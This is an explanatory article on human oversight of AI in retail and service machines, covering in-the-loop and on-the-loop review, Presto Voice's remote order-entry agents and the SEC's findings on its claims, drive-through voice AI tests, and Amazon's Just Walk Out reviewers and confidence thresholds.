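# Human oversight of personalised AI in shops and service machines

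## What people do inside automated shops and service machines

Shops and service businesses use artificial intelligence (AI) to take orders, recommend goods, charge for purchases, answer complaints and identify shoppers. In a few experiments, an AI system has run the whole shop. Most of these systems rely on people who check, correct or replace the AI's decisions, often out of the customer's sight.

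This work is usually called human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, defines oversight in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS also warns that adding a person does not by itself lead to better decisions. Much depends on where that person is placed and what they can change.

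### The main terms

Personalisation means using what a business knows about a particular customer to decide what to offer, charge, tell or allow them. A coffee kiosk personalises when it puts a regular customer's usual drink at the top of the screen or gives her a discount, but not when it shows everyone the same ten drinks.

A human is *in the loop* when a person must act before the system's decision takes effect. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. They distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. If a refund waits until a worker presses "approve", the worker is in the loop, even if pressing it has become routine. If the refund goes out after thirty seconds unless the worker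 blocks it, the worker is on the loop. The two screens may look similar, but a distracted worker delays the refund in the first case and lets it go out unchecked in the second. A single machine can also combine the two, requiring approval for refunds but not for recommendations, so the claim that a shop "has a human in the loop" means little unless it specifies which decisions the person must approve.

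In a handover, a customer or task passes from the machine to a person. Some systems hand over when their estimated certainty falls below a chosen level, but the EDPS cautions that a system designed without a way to pass cases on may continue even when uncertainty is high. In an override, a person replaces the system's recommendation with a different decision. A handover need not end in an override, since the person who takes over may reach the same answer as the system.

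Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and researchers have found it even in experienced radiologists. A worker may have full power to override the machine and almost never use it. The EDPS argues that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

The intervention rate, the share of transactions in which a person acts, depends heavily on which people are counted. Suppose a drinks kiosk handles 1,000 orders in a day. Shop staff step in on 40 orders, remote workers correct another 150, and every customer presses a button to confirm. The intervention rate is 4 percent for shop staff, 19 percent for all workers and 100 percent if customers are included, so a company could advertise the lowest figure without miscalculating.

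### One order at a coffee kiosk

In this example, the kiosk stands in a railway station, takes spoken orders and recognises regular customers through an app. Lena usually buys a flat white with oat milk. One morning the kiosk suggests adding hazelnut syrup and offers a discount on a pastry. She declines both, repeats that she wants oat milk, confirms the order and pays. The speech software has transcribed "oat milk" as "whole milk", and the robot arm starts to prepare the wrong drink. People can act on this order at five places.

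Before Lena arrives, the manager has already capped discounts at 20 percent and barred the kiosk from suggesting nut syrups to anyone who lists a nut allergy. Baum and Laux count such rules as "anticipatory" oversight, provided that someone can check how the system behaves and revise them. Rules can also govern decisions that happen too fast for anyone to stop. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking in a car, whose sensitivity a person can adjust beforehand. The kiosk's equivalent setting is how close a hand can get before the arm stops.

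Lena approves her order by pressing "confirm". The machine won't make the coffee until she does, so the customer is the human in the loop for her own order. But her approval covers only what she can see, and this screen shows "flat white, no syrup" without naming the milk.

While the arm works, someone can still take over. Lena can cancel the order, a worker behind the counter can stop the arm and make the drink by hand, and a remote worker listening from another city can change "whole" to "oat" if the milk is not yet in the cup. Taking over differs from later checking mainly because it happens before the decision takes effect, however long the wait. On Baum and Laux's account, holding a batch of orders for an hour of review still counts as live oversight, because the reviewer can change them before they are carried out.

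If nobody stops the arm, someone can still check afterwards. The next morning the manager reads the log, finds Lena's complaint and refunds her. A refund fully reverses a wrong charge, but it does little for a customer who has drunk milk she is allergic to.

Lastly, people label examples, which means attaching the right answer to each one so that the system can later learn from it. A worker plays the recording and types what Lena said, and a developer can then use the sound and the words to train the speech software. The worker may never touch a live order. *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (Andersen and Maalej, 2023) describes active learning, a way to reduce this work. The software ranks unlabelled examples by how much each is likely to improve it, often based on how uncertain its own answer is, and people label only the top of the list.

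Customers, workers, managers and developers can each fill most of these places, though with different powers.

| Place | Customer | Shop worker or remote worker | Manager or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules beforehand | Enters an allergy in the app | Marks oat milk as sold out | Caps discounts; decides when the kiosk must call for help |
| Approving a decision | Confirms the order | Approves a small refund | Approves a large refund |
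| Taking over during it | Cancels or changes the drink | Corrects the order or makes the drink by hand | Switches the kiosk off |
| Checking it afterwards | Disputes a charge | Compares video with the receipt | Reads the week's complaints |
| Labelling data | Rates the drink | Transcribes recordings | Chooses which examples enter the training set |

### Correcting a sale and improving the system

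The phrase "human in the loop" covers two jobs: correcting the current transaction and improving how the system handles later ones. These jobs are largely separate in practice, but a single action sometimes does both. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, gives the example of the spam button in an email service. A user presses it to get rid of one message, which also helps train the filter. Rahwan distinguishes this use of people to improve accuracy from their use to regulate a system's behaviour, where a person catches errors and can be held accountable. In a shop, the regulatory role can leave an assistant answerable for a decision she had only ten seconds to read.

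At the kiosk, a worker sees Lena's face, apologises and makes her a new flat white with oat milk. This fixes Lena's order, but whether it helps the next customer depends on what the business does with the correction.

A correction can become training data if someone saves the recording, attaches the right words and adds the pair to the training set. A developer then has to retrain the software and install the new version. Andersen and Maalej treat collecting corrections and retraining as separate designs. "Thumbs Up or Down" lets users correct an output, while "Continuous Learning" retrains the model at intervals, perhaps daily or whenever enough new labels have come in. A company can easily build the feedback button and leave out the retraining. It may have good reasons to hesitate, since labelling and retraining both cost money and the people making corrections also make mistakes.

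A correction can also lead a manager to change a rule. After the fourth complaint about milk, the manager has the confirmation screen show the type of milk. The speech software hasn't improved, but the next customer can catch the error before the arm moves. This change takes an afternoon, and for a small shop it is probably a better fix than improving the software.

A worker's correction may also go unrecorded. If she remakes a drink from her own jug, the log shows one completed sale, and the manager never learns that anything went wrong.

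Corrections can be slow to reach an AI model even where people collect them carefully. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors for three months while they reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 students. Each tutor gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of that feedback before it affected students, so it went into the model only once. The tutors disliked not seeing what their work changed, and they still doubted whether it mattered after the interface was redesigned. Eight tutors on one statistics course are weak evidence about retail, but a shop worker who reports bad recommendations through a form and never hears back is in much the same position.

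### Why personalisation makes checking harder

A reviewer who watches a video can see which item left a shelf, and two careful reviewers will usually agree. But only Lena knows whether hazelnut syrup was a good suggestion for her. If she accepts the syrup and dislikes it, the kiosk's records contain an accepted recommendation and a sale, which look like success. If she refuses it and orders tea, the records do not show whether the suggestion was poor or she had a sore throat. A reviewer could judge a little better by seeing her past orders and allergies, but that would expose her personal data to more people.

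Unequal prices are harder for customers to notice. Lena knows what she paid but not what the person behind her paid. Only someone with access to the shop's records can discover that the kiosk gives regulars smaller discounts than it gives newcomers. A shop that relies only on customers to check the system may therefore learn something about taste but miss unequal prices.

Two recent machines differ in how much they let the customer correct. *Instrumentation and Control System for AI-Based Skin Type Classification* (Suhud, Caniago and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype skincare vending machine that photographs the customer's forearm. Image-recognition software classifies the skin as dry, oily, sensitive or normal, and a motor releases a sample of the lotion matched to that type. The workflow has no step for the customer to dispute the skin type or pick another lotion. The software classified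 91.2 percent of cases correctly and got about one in eleven wrong. Suhud and colleagues acknowledge that a limited set of images and controlled conditions may not represent real shoppers. The motor released a sample in 48 of 50 trials, but that count would include samples of the wrong lotion.

The machine also stores its interaction data for "system optimisation". A photograph stored with the wrong skin type does not help developers until someone corrects the skin type. A "this is not my skin type" button would let customers override the machine's classification and give developers a label. The labels would be imperfect, because the machine is partly meant for people who do not know which product suits them.

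BRILLO, a robot bartender from the University of Naples Federico II, leaves much more to the customer. It has a talking head and an industrial arm, recognises returning customers by their faces, and recommends drinks. Rossi, Rossi and colleagues, in *BRILLO*, describe a conversation in which the customer can refuse a suggestion, change the order, confirm or reject it, and stop the news items that the robot recites while it mixes. After a refusal, the robot tries another way of choosing a drink, and eventually asks what the customer wants. These corrections apply to the current visit, but customers can also rate past drinks from 1 to 5, which affects later visits. For most types of customer, the robot looks for a similar drink after a score of 3 or more, and returns to suggesting what customers order most after a lower score. It does this with a stored profile and a fixed rule, without retraining.

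Spoken corrections help only if the software understands them. Rossi and colleagues tested a robot's software on nine kinds of remark, and it scored lowest on rejections of an order, recognising only three in four. The robot also estimates people's mood and engagement from their faces, voices and words to decide what to say, but none of the nine remarks lets them correct that estimate.

At a technology fair in Rome, 116 people tried the robot BRILLO or watched others use it. In the noisy crowd, the robot misunderstood what the customer wanted an average of 0.76 times per session and asked them to repeat themselves 1.10 times. People found it attractive and easy to learn. But each customer used the robot only once, so it had no record of their earlier preferences, and the trial could not show whether a customer's rating improves the next recommendation.

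### What to ask of each arrangement

A checklist from the EDPS (2026) ties the strength of oversight to the risk for the people affected. A machine that might serve the wrong coffee needs less oversight than one that might wrongly accuse a customer of theft. Even light oversight has to work, though. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) gives four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and the intention to do the job properly.

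The errors a remote worker can catch depend on what the worker sees or hears. A worker who hears Lena's voice can notice that her order has the wrong milk, but even a diligent one can't if they see only the text "flat white, no syrup". For a personalised decision, it also matters whether the worker sees anything about the customer beyond the current order.

Workers overseeing these systems may have little time or authority to intervene. DLA Piper, a law firm that has commented on the checklist, observes that a policy may keep a person "in the loop" while the real workflow gives that person little time. The EDPS notes that workers may let a bad output stand because they fear the consequences if the machine later turns out to have been right.

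The business can measure success by drinks sold, seconds per order, refunds or the share of orders that staff never touched. If staff rarely intervene, the software may be making few errors, or the workers may be missing them. To find out which, the kiosk's owner would have to compare finished orders with what customers wanted, including the orders that no worker touched.

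## Presto Voice: remote workers who entered drive-through orders

At a drive-through restaurant, a worker normally listens to customers' spoken orders and enters them into the ordering system. Presto Automation, a Californian company that had mainly sold tablets for paying at the table, marketed Presto Voice as software that could do this job. In five filings between October 2022 and May 2023, the company claimed that the product eliminated human order taking, but people it had hired and trained, mostly in the Philippines and India, entered the vast majority of the orders that went through its own software.

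The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, described the system in *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025). Few commercial AI systems have such a detailed record of what their workers did. Presto settled the case in January 2025 without admitting or denying the findings, so they never went through a contested hearing. But several of the figures come from Presto's own later filings, and the SEC quotes messages that executives sent each other at the time. The SEC (2025) said it imposed no civil penalty because of Presto's cooperation and remedial efforts.

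### From the car to the kitchen

Presto sold two technologies under the name Presto Voice. Until September 2022, every unit in commercial use ran on software from another company, Hi Auto. Presto's executives understood that human agents supported Hi Auto's software to some extent, but according to the SEC they did not know in detail how much. Presto then began installing its own software at other restaurant chains.

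When a driver at one of those restaurants asked for, say, a cheeseburger without onions, Presto's software turned the spoken words into text and displayed it to an agent in another country. The agent entered the order into the ordering system, and the software then read a confirmation aloud to the driver. Presto had designed this version to rely on agents for every order, but a driver could easily believe that a machine had done the whole job.

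The agent was in the loop by Baum and Laux's test, because no food was made unless the agent acted. But "in the loop" suggests someone who checks a machine's decision, and here the machine decided very little. It transcribed what the customer said, and the agent worked out which menu items the customer wanted.

The SEC describes agents working from text and does not mention recordings. On that description, an agent could have noticed a request for something the restaurant didn't sell, but only a customer listening closely to the confirmation could have caught the software mishearing "without onions" as "with onions".

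In June 2023 Presto began to pilot a more advanced version of Presto Voice at a few restaurants. It added an AI component that could complete some orders by itself, but human agents still had to enter about 70 percent of orders until at least December. Most restaurants using Presto's own software kept the original version throughout that time.

### One hundred orders, counted two ways

Presto's 2022 investor presentations reported "automated order completion" rates of 95 to 99 percent at its largest voice customer, whose restaurants used Hi Auto's software. In January 2023 Presto also claimed "non-intervention" rates consistently above 95 percent. Both terms meant only that restaurant staff had not stepped in, so an order could count even if an agent abroad had entered it.

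The table applies a 95 percent non-intervention rate to 100 orders on each version of Presto's own software.

| Out of 100 orders | Original version | Version piloted from June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant staff stepped in | 5 | 5 |
| A remote agent entered the order | 100 | About 70 |
| No remote agent entered the order | 0 | At most about 30 |

Even the figure of 30 may overstate how much the later version did on its own. Restaurant staff may have helped with some of those orders, and Presto said in its annual report of October 2023 that agents also reviewed, validated and corrected orders. In December 2023 Presto disclosed that the non-intervention rate averaged 85 percent across restaurants using its own software, and that only certain locations reached 95 percent. Restaurant staff were therefore stepping in on an average of 15 orders in every 100, on top of the work that agents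 did.

The narrower count, which covers only on-site staff, is useful to a restaurant manager because it shows how often the crew must leave the grill to deal with the speaker. Investors needed the wider count, which includes remote agents, because if every order needs an agent, each new restaurant adds to the wage bill and the business grows more like a call centre than a software company. A count limited to on-site staff would also leave out Amazon's purchase reviewers and the people who steer delivery robots from another city.

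In January 2022, before Presto had installed any of its own software, one executive told another that with humans in the loop "accuracy is not a major concern". That October, a senior executive warned colleagues against telling customers about an "automation rate", because the term implied that nobody was supervising. The executives then discussed what to call it instead. In January 2023, an executive objected that Presto was advertising accuracy above 95 percent to investors while the "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns.

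Presto corrected the record in stages, and only after it learned of the SEC's investigation. In November 2023 it disclosed that more than 70 percent of orders needed an agent. News outlets reported that figure, including The Star in *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans*. In December Presto explained that the 70 percent applied only to the few pilot restaurants and that agents handled every order at most of the others. An analyst who followed the company's shares told the SEC's investigators, in effect, that he or she had taken "non-intervention" to mean that no human was involved.

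### Letting the AI make mistakes

In May 2024 Presto announced a test of Pure AI, a version without remote agents. If the software detected that it could not complete an order, it passed the customer to a worker in the restaurant. Restaurant Dive pointed out that three months earlier Presto had reported that its most advanced version needed human help at least 70 percent of the time. Presto did not respond when the publication asked how it had gone from that level of human help to a version without remote agents.

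In Restaurant Business' *Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*, Gee Lefevre, then Presto's interim chief executive, said the company had changed the software's "confidence intervals" to let it go further by itself. He seems to have meant its confidence threshold, the level of certainty below which it hands over to a person. If the software is 80 percent sure that a driver asked for a large drink, it hands over at a threshold of 90 percent but carries on at 70 percent. Lowering the threshold therefore immediately reduces the number of interventions, even if the software understands speech no better than before.

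Lefevre argued for this on the grounds that agents stepped in too often and too early, so the AI rarely worked through the unusual orders that would improve it. He has a point about conversation, because if an agent takes over as soon as a driver says something odd, the software never asks its own follow-up question or gets the driver's answer.

But agents also supply labelled examples. Each time an agent read "cheeseburger, no onions" and entered the right items, Presto had a request paired with a correct answer. Without the agent, the software attempts more orders, but Presto has less reliable information about which attempts failed, since a driver who finds the onions after driving away may never complain. An agent could instead let the AI finish its attempt and then correct any mistakes, which would give the software practice and still produce labelled examples, though Presto would still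 have to pay the agent.

Cost may have mattered as much as learning. Lefevre described human-supported AI as accurate but costly, and Presto had warned in February 2024 of "substantial doubt" about its future because it was short of cash. The restaurants and their customers bore some of the risk of switching to Pure AI. Presto told restaurants in the test that Pure AI would probably perform worse at first and then improve quickly. Lefevre later said Pure AI's efficiency was "significantly higher" than that of the version with agents, but declined to give numbers.

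Presto did not abandon remote agents. An undated product page from Presto lists four ways to run the system.

| Mode | Who leads the order | What remote agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-led | Remote agents | Enter orders through Presto's system |
| Supervised AI | The AI | Watch constantly in case a problem arises |
| Unsupervised AI | The AI | Help when a problem arises |
| Pure AI | The AI | Nothing |

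The agent-led mode looks much like the original system. In the supervised AI mode, the agent is on the loop and can rescue an order but no longer has to enter it. The name "unsupervised" is confusing because people remain on call in that mode. A restaurant can choose any of the four modes, so knowing that it uses Presto Voice is little help in working out who takes its orders.

The product page also describes automatic suggestions of extra items, based on the driver's order so far, the season and the time of day. These suggestions need no record of the individual driver, so they are not personalisation in the strict sense.

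### What outside tests can measure

There appears to be no public, independent test of Presto's accuracy or speed. In a 2026 report on the company's new funding, Restaurant Business wrote that order accuracy had improved but that Presto again declined to give a figure.

There is just as little evidence on learning. Presto's agents produced thousands of potential training examples, but the SEC does not say whether developers used them. It gives only one figure, about 70 percent, for the pilot between June and December 2023, which cannot show whether there was any gradual improvement.

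The nearest independent evidence comes from Intouch Insight's *Drive-Thru Study* (2025), for which paid shoppers posing as ordinary customers made 120 visits to three chains that were testing voice AI. The results do not identify any of the AI systems as Presto's. Customers received the right food 81 percent of the time when the AI took the whole order and 95 percent of the time when an employee took over partway through. Employees mostly stepped in because the AI could not handle a special request, a question or an item that had run out, so they probably achieved their higher accuracy on harder orders. But they took over on only about 25 visits, so one more mistake would have lowered their accuracy by about four percentage points.

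The same study is less convincing on speed. Service at the AI restaurants was about 20 seconds faster than the average for all 13 chains in the main study, but that average includes coffee and chicken chains, which tend to be slower than burger chains whether a person or AI takes the order. In Intouch Insight's *2026 Drive-Thru Study* (2026), shoppers again made 120 visits, this time to Burger King, Taco Bell and Wendy's restaurants that were reported to use voice AI. Compared with ordinary visits to the same three brands, the difference in total time fell to one second.

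Intouch's *Drive-Thru Study 2026* (2026) reports that accuracy at the AI restaurants rose from 82.5 percent in 2025 to 90.8 percent in 2026, and presents this as voice AI moving from behind to ahead. However, the AI took part or all of the order on only 92 of the 120 visits, and 90.8 percent corresponds to 109 correct orders out of 120. The score therefore seems to include 28 visits on which the AI took none of the order, which would make it a better measure of accuracy at restaurants that have voice AI than of the AI's own accuracy.

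The AI finished 77 orders by itself, which is 84 percent of the orders it worked on and 64 percent of all visits. *Checkers & Rally's AI Cuts Crew Handoffs in Half*, an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, cites a figure of 40 percent from QSR Magazine for mystery shops at the same three chains and calls it double the previous year's rate. That is hard to reconcile with Intouch's counts for either year.

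A mystery shopper will usually notice when an employee's voice replaces the machine's, but she has no way to notice an agent in Manila typing the order while a synthetic voice reads it back. Had shoppers tested the original Presto Voice, they could have recorded a very low rate of human help at restaurants where people entered every order. The Next Web's *Taco Bell's voice AI expansion* reports that employees stepped in on 3 percent of mystery shoppers' orders at Bojangles, 30 percent at Taco Bell and 33 percent at Wendy's. These rates cover only help from restaurant employees and would not reveal any remote workers. To learn about those, a tester would need the vendor's logs or staffing records.

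### Drive-through voice ordering in late 2026

Large chains have kept investing in voice ordering despite some public failures. McDonald's tested a system from IBM at more than 100 restaurants from 2021 and shut it down in July 2024, after customers posted videos of its errors. In one, the AI kept adding chicken nuggets while the customers begged it to stop. By June 2026 the chain was trying again with a Google-backed assistant, nicknamed Archy, at five restaurants around Chicago, according to Techlicious' *McDonald's quietly tests AI drive-thru ordering at 5 Chicago locations* (2026). A franchise owner in the trial said Archy could respond when a returning customer asked for "my usual". An employee who takes over a personalised order like this cannot check it without seeing the customer's past orders.

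The same owner claimed that Archy completed roughly 90 percent of orders without human intervention, which McDonald's had not confirmed. In September McDonald's told investors that Archy was more than 90 percent accurate and announced a US rollout from 2027. PYMNTS's *McDonald's Puts AI in Charge of the Drive-Thru* notes that the accuracy figure is self-reported and unaudited. The two figures measure different things, since an AI can complete an order without help and still get it wrong.

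Taco Bell is expanding its use of drive-through voice AI after earlier doubts. In 2025 a customer's attempt to order 18,000 cups of water went viral, and in May 2026 *The next wave of AI drive-thrus is here* (Lazarus, 2026) still described the chain as rethinking its rollout. By July it had Omilia's voice AI in more than 890 restaurants across 38 states (Revell, 2026, *Taco Bell ramps up voice AI use across nearly 900 drive-thrus*). In November *Taco Bell Put AI in 900 Drive-Thrus* (Small, 2026) gave a target of more than 1,500 by the end of the year. The chain's parent company reports a 6 percent rise in drive-through satisfaction. Taco Bell also says that restaurants with the system keep their workers longer (Infobae, 2026, *Taco Bell pone inteligencia artificial en 890 locales*). These are the companies' own figures, and better-run restaurants may have received the software first.

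Hi Auto, Presto's early supplier, now runs ordering at nearly 500 Bojangles restaurants. Keefner (2026) writes in *Conversational AI Drive-Thru* that Bojangles added about 550 menu entries in the first month to handle what customers asked for. Some of the improvement in such systems evidently comes from people rewriting the menu the AI uses. Keefner also warns that the published success rates of around 98 percent come from the companies and should not be read as the share of orders completed without help.

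Arc, a start-up that Lazarus profiled, claims its AI gets more than 95 percent of orders right on its own. It says it checks both that the AI finished without human help and that the food matched the request. That is a better definition than Presto's, but the figure comes from Arc itself. Customer Experience Dive reported in April 2026 that Presto Phoenix, the company now behind Presto's technology, was extending a pilot with Dairy Queen to at least 25 franchisees.

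Some chains have concluded that customers want a person. Chick-fil-A's chief executive said in October 2026 that employees would keep taking its drive-through orders, Betz (2026) reports in *Chick-fil-A rules out AI drive-thru ordering as fast-food rivals embrace technology*. Burger King is still testing AI ordering at 50 to 70 restaurants, but one of its technology executives said that some customers drove away because they did not want to talk to a bot. The chain is now building a way for customers to choose a human, according to Entrepreneur's *Burger King Is Rethinking AI Drive-Thrus*. If this works, customers who would have driven away, and so never appeared in the figures, will stay and order. Burger King's intervention rate may well rise as a result, even if the AI makes no more mistakes than before.

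## Amazon Just Walk Out: reviewers who check uncertain purchases

Just Walk Out is Amazon's system for running shops without a checkout. Customers show a payment card at a gate, take what they want and leave, and the software works out what they owe. Amazon launched it in 2018 in a convenience shop at its Seattle headquarters, later installed it in its Amazon Fresh grocery shops, and now sells it to stadiums, airports and hospitals. Presto's agents entered every order at most restaurants that used Presto's own software, but Amazon says its reviewers check only a small minority of visits. A news report put the number of reviews far higher, though Amazon and the report may have been counting different things.

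### From the shelf to the receipt

At the gate, the system links the shopper's payment card to a temporary numeric code. Ceiling cameras follow the shopper, and when the shopper takes a can of soda from a shelf, the software adds it to a virtual cart. If the shopper puts the can back, the software removes it. Small goods such as chewing gum are hard to see on camera, so weight sensors on the shelves help to detect them. Amazon says that the code disappears when the shopper leaves and that the next visit gets a new one. If so, the system needs a card to charge but no record of the shopper's earlier purchases. It is personalised only in the narrow sense that it works out what each shopper owes.

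Each time a shopper takes an item from a shelf or puts one back, the software has to identify the item, the action and the shopper. If two people reach into a fridge together, it may detect that a yogurt has gone but not who took it. This hardly matters if they entered on the same card, because Amazon sends the group a single receipt. If they are strangers, Amazon may charge one of them for the other's yogurt.

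*Proactive resolution of event information* (Camp, Kumar and colleagues, 2021), an Amazon patent, describes how an uncertain purchase reaches a human reviewer. The system gives the item, the action and the shopper separate confidence scores. If any score does not exceed its threshold, the system sends the evidence to an "associate", Amazon's word for a worker, who identifies all three. The inventors wanted this to happen almost at once, while the shopper was still in the building. But Fortune (2024) reported that receipts arrived between a few minutes and several hours after customers checked out. Human review may explain some of the delay, but Amazon has also said that its older software could take time to reach a confident answer in unusual cases.

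Another patent, *Identifying user-item interactions in an automated facility* (2022), describes a screen that shows the reviewer the video, a timeline of the visit and photographs of the shelf before and after. Three associates can answer the same question, and an "escalation associate" compares their answers and settles any differences. A later screen lists everything the shopper took and has a button for sending the receipt. If an associate was unsure about an item, the screen shows the next reviewer that answer with a request to confirm it. This saves time, but a reviewer who sees someone else's answer first may agree with it too readily.

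Companies do not always build what they patent, but Dilip Kumar, an Amazon vice president and a co-inventor of the 2021 patent, described a similar process to Del Rey (2024), in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech*. If the software's confidence falls below a threshold, a person may verify the visit before the customer gets a receipt. Staff also review a sample of visits close to the threshold to learn what made the software uncertain.

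By Baum and Laux's test, the reviewer is in the loop for any visit where the customer gets a receipt only after the reviewer answers. No one, including the customer, is in the loop for the other visits. Lena could confirm her coffee order before the machine made it, but a Just Walk Out customer saw the bill only after leaving and could then only dispute it.

### Seven hundred reviews per thousand sales

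In May 2023 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon had more than 1,000 people in India working on Just Walk Out in mid-2022. They labelled images and videos to train the software and double-checked some transactions. Retail Insight Network quotes the reporter, Theo Wayt, as writing that the system required about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales, compared with an internal target of 20 to 50. Some later accounts, including Outsource Accelerator's *Amazon’s checkout system relies on Indian workers for human review*, give the target as 50.

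The report drew little attention until April 2024, when Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery shops. Social media posts then claimed that workers in India watched customers shop and added up their bills by hand. Wayt wrote that the way his story had gone viral showed how online media can distort information.

Amazon called the reports erroneous. It said that its associates label shopping data and do not watch live video to generate receipts. In a statement quoted by Outsource Accelerator, it added that associates may validate "a small minority" of visits where the software lacks complete confidence. Jon Jenkins, the vice president in charge of Just Walk Out, told Hadero in *Amazon removed Just Walk Out from many of its own stores* that fewer than 1,000 people did this work, but would not give the exact number or the share of visits they reviewed. Kumar told Del Rey that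 700 in 1,000 "sounds high". He accepted that staff had tagged a significant portion of early visits to large shops, but said they did so to train the software, not while it was generating the receipts.

Amazon denied that reviewers watched shoppers live, but this does not show how often people decided what a customer paid. A reviewer could watch a recording after the shopper had left and still change the bill. Reviews could also have been much more common two years before April 2024, when Amazon described them as a "small minority". *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores* reports that Amazon said the share of sales needing human review had fallen since 2022.

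The Information's figure counts reviews, and a single sale can need several. If three associates looked at every uncertain visit, 700 reviews would cover only about 233 sales, or 23 percent. The count may also include labelling for training, since Kumar said the figure was "probably a combination". But Wayt wrote that the system *required* these reviews and that Amazon wanted far fewer of them. That sounds more like checks needed to complete sales than labelling, because Amazon could choose how much labelling to do. Amazon's records could settle the matter, but neither executive would give a percentage.

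The size of the shops may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose the software is unsure about 3 items in every 100, at random. A customer who buys 2 items then has about a 6 percent chance of needing a review, while one who buys 30 has about a 60 percent chance, even though the software is equally good in both cases. Jenkins said in Forrester's *No, Amazon Isn’t Killing Just Walk Out* that small shops needed little or no human intervention, which could be true even if the grocery shops needed a great deal.

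### When a review is worth its cost

A shop that wanted to avoid every possible mistake would have someone review every visit, but it would then be paying for a cashier in another country. A simple rule for choosing which visits to review is:

**Review when p × r × c > k**

Here *p* is the chance that the receipt is wrong, *r* is the share of errors a reviewer fixes, *c* is the cost of an error and *k* is the cost of a review. The left side is the money a review saves on average.

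Suppose an error costs $5, a review costs $0.20 and a reviewer fixes 80 percent of errors. These numbers are invented, because Amazon has not published the real ones. Reviewing a visit with a 10 percent chance of error saves $0.40 on average, which is more than the review costs, but at a 2 percent chance it saves only $0.08. A review breaks even when the chance of error is 5 percent ($0.20 ÷ (0.8 × $5)), so the shop should send a visit to a reviewer whenever the software's confidence in the receipt is below 95 percent.

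The threshold depends as much on the reviewers and the goods as on the software:

| Invented case | Review pays when the chance of error exceeds |
|---|---|
| An error costs $5, a review costs $0.20 and reviewers fix 80% of errors | 5% |
| An error costs only $1 | 25% |
| Hurried reviewers fix only 40% of errors | 10% |
| Three reviewers cost $0.60 and together fix 95% of errors | About 13% |

The cost of an error is harder to estimate than the table suggests. If the software misses a sandwich, the shop loses the price of it. If the software charges for a sandwich the customer put back, the shop must handle a complaint and may lose the customer. A shop that cares about its reputation could reasonably assign a higher cost to overcharging and review more of the purchases where it might happen.

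Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, sells other businesses a similar review service, in which they choose the level of confidence that triggers a human check. A business that sets this level by intuition may pay for thousands of pointless reviews or let through errors it could have fixed cheaply.

### When the software misjudges its own certainty

The rule works only if the software's confidence is well calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the software is right. For example, about 98 percent of the receipts in which the software is 98 percent confident should be correct.

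Suppose the software gives each of 1,000 receipts a confidence of 98 percent, but only 90 percent of them are correct. With the original invented costs, the shop expects 20 errors and sends all the receipts without review, but there are actually 100. Reviewing all 1,000 visits would have cost $200 and fixed 80 errors worth $400, so the shop lost $200 by trusting the software.

An underconfident system wastes money by sending too many receipts to reviewers. If the software assigns 90 percent confidence to each of 1,000 receipts, but 99 percent of them are correct, the shop reviews them all and spends $200 to fix eight errors worth $40 in total.

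Overconfidence is harder to spot because reviewers never see the receipts in which the software was wrongly confident. Even if they correct every mistake they see, the worst errors could still reach customers. Checking extra visits close to the threshold, as Kumar described, reveals little about mistakes made at 99 percent confidence. The shop also needs to check a random sample of all its visits. AWS's *Using Amazon Augmented AI for Human Review* gives examples of sending people both low-confidence results and random samples.

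Customer complaints are a poor substitute for such a sample. Customers charged twice for a salad will probably complain, but few will report that they weren't charged for one. A manager who relied on complaints alone could therefore wrongly conclude that the software overcharges more often than it undercharges, make it more lenient, and lose more stock.

Poor calibration can also harm customers who complain. Camp and colleagues describe a version of their system that checks the confidence scores when a customer disputes a purchase after leaving. If all the scores were high, the system can record the dispute in the customer's profile as possible fraud. This might help to catch dishonest claims if the software is well calibrated, but if it gives high scores to a mistake, an honest customer can be billed wrongly and then recorded as a possible fraudster. The patent also allows the threshold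 for human review to vary with the customer. There is no public evidence that Amazon has used either feature in its shops, but both would make a checkout system more personalised than Amazon's account of temporary codes suggests.

### Why reviews should become rarer

Each review can produce a labelled video clip. Retraining the software on these clips should make it more certain about similar visits, so fewer should fall below the threshold. Amazon's *Enhancing Just Walk Out technology with multi-modal AI* (2024) says that difficult visits make up a small fraction of the data but are the most informative about the software's mistakes.

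This gives a company reason to review more visits at first than the formula recommends. In the invented example, reviewing a visit with a 2 percent chance of error saves an average of $0.08 on the receipt, $0.12 less than the review costs. The review is still worth doing if the labelled clip is worth more than $0.12 for training. Each of the first thousand clips from a new type of shop may well be worth that much, though the hundred-thousandth probably isn't. Kumar's account of heavy tagging in the first large shops fits this pattern.

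Reviewers' answers can also help a shop without retraining the model. Camp and colleagues propose grouping disputed and low-confidence cases to look for a common cause. If many cases involve two similar soft drink cans on the same shelf, a manager can move one of the drinks.

In July 2024 Amazon announced a new version of the software that analyses data from all the cameras and sensors together instead of working through a visit one step at a time. The company's researchers also described a cycle in which software selects difficult visits, labels many of them automatically and adds them to the training data with "minimal manual intervention". If the labelling software confuses the same two cans as the checkout software, the new examples will reinforce the mistake, so people would still need to check some of them. Amazon claimed that the new version was more accurate but gave no error rate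 or review rate.

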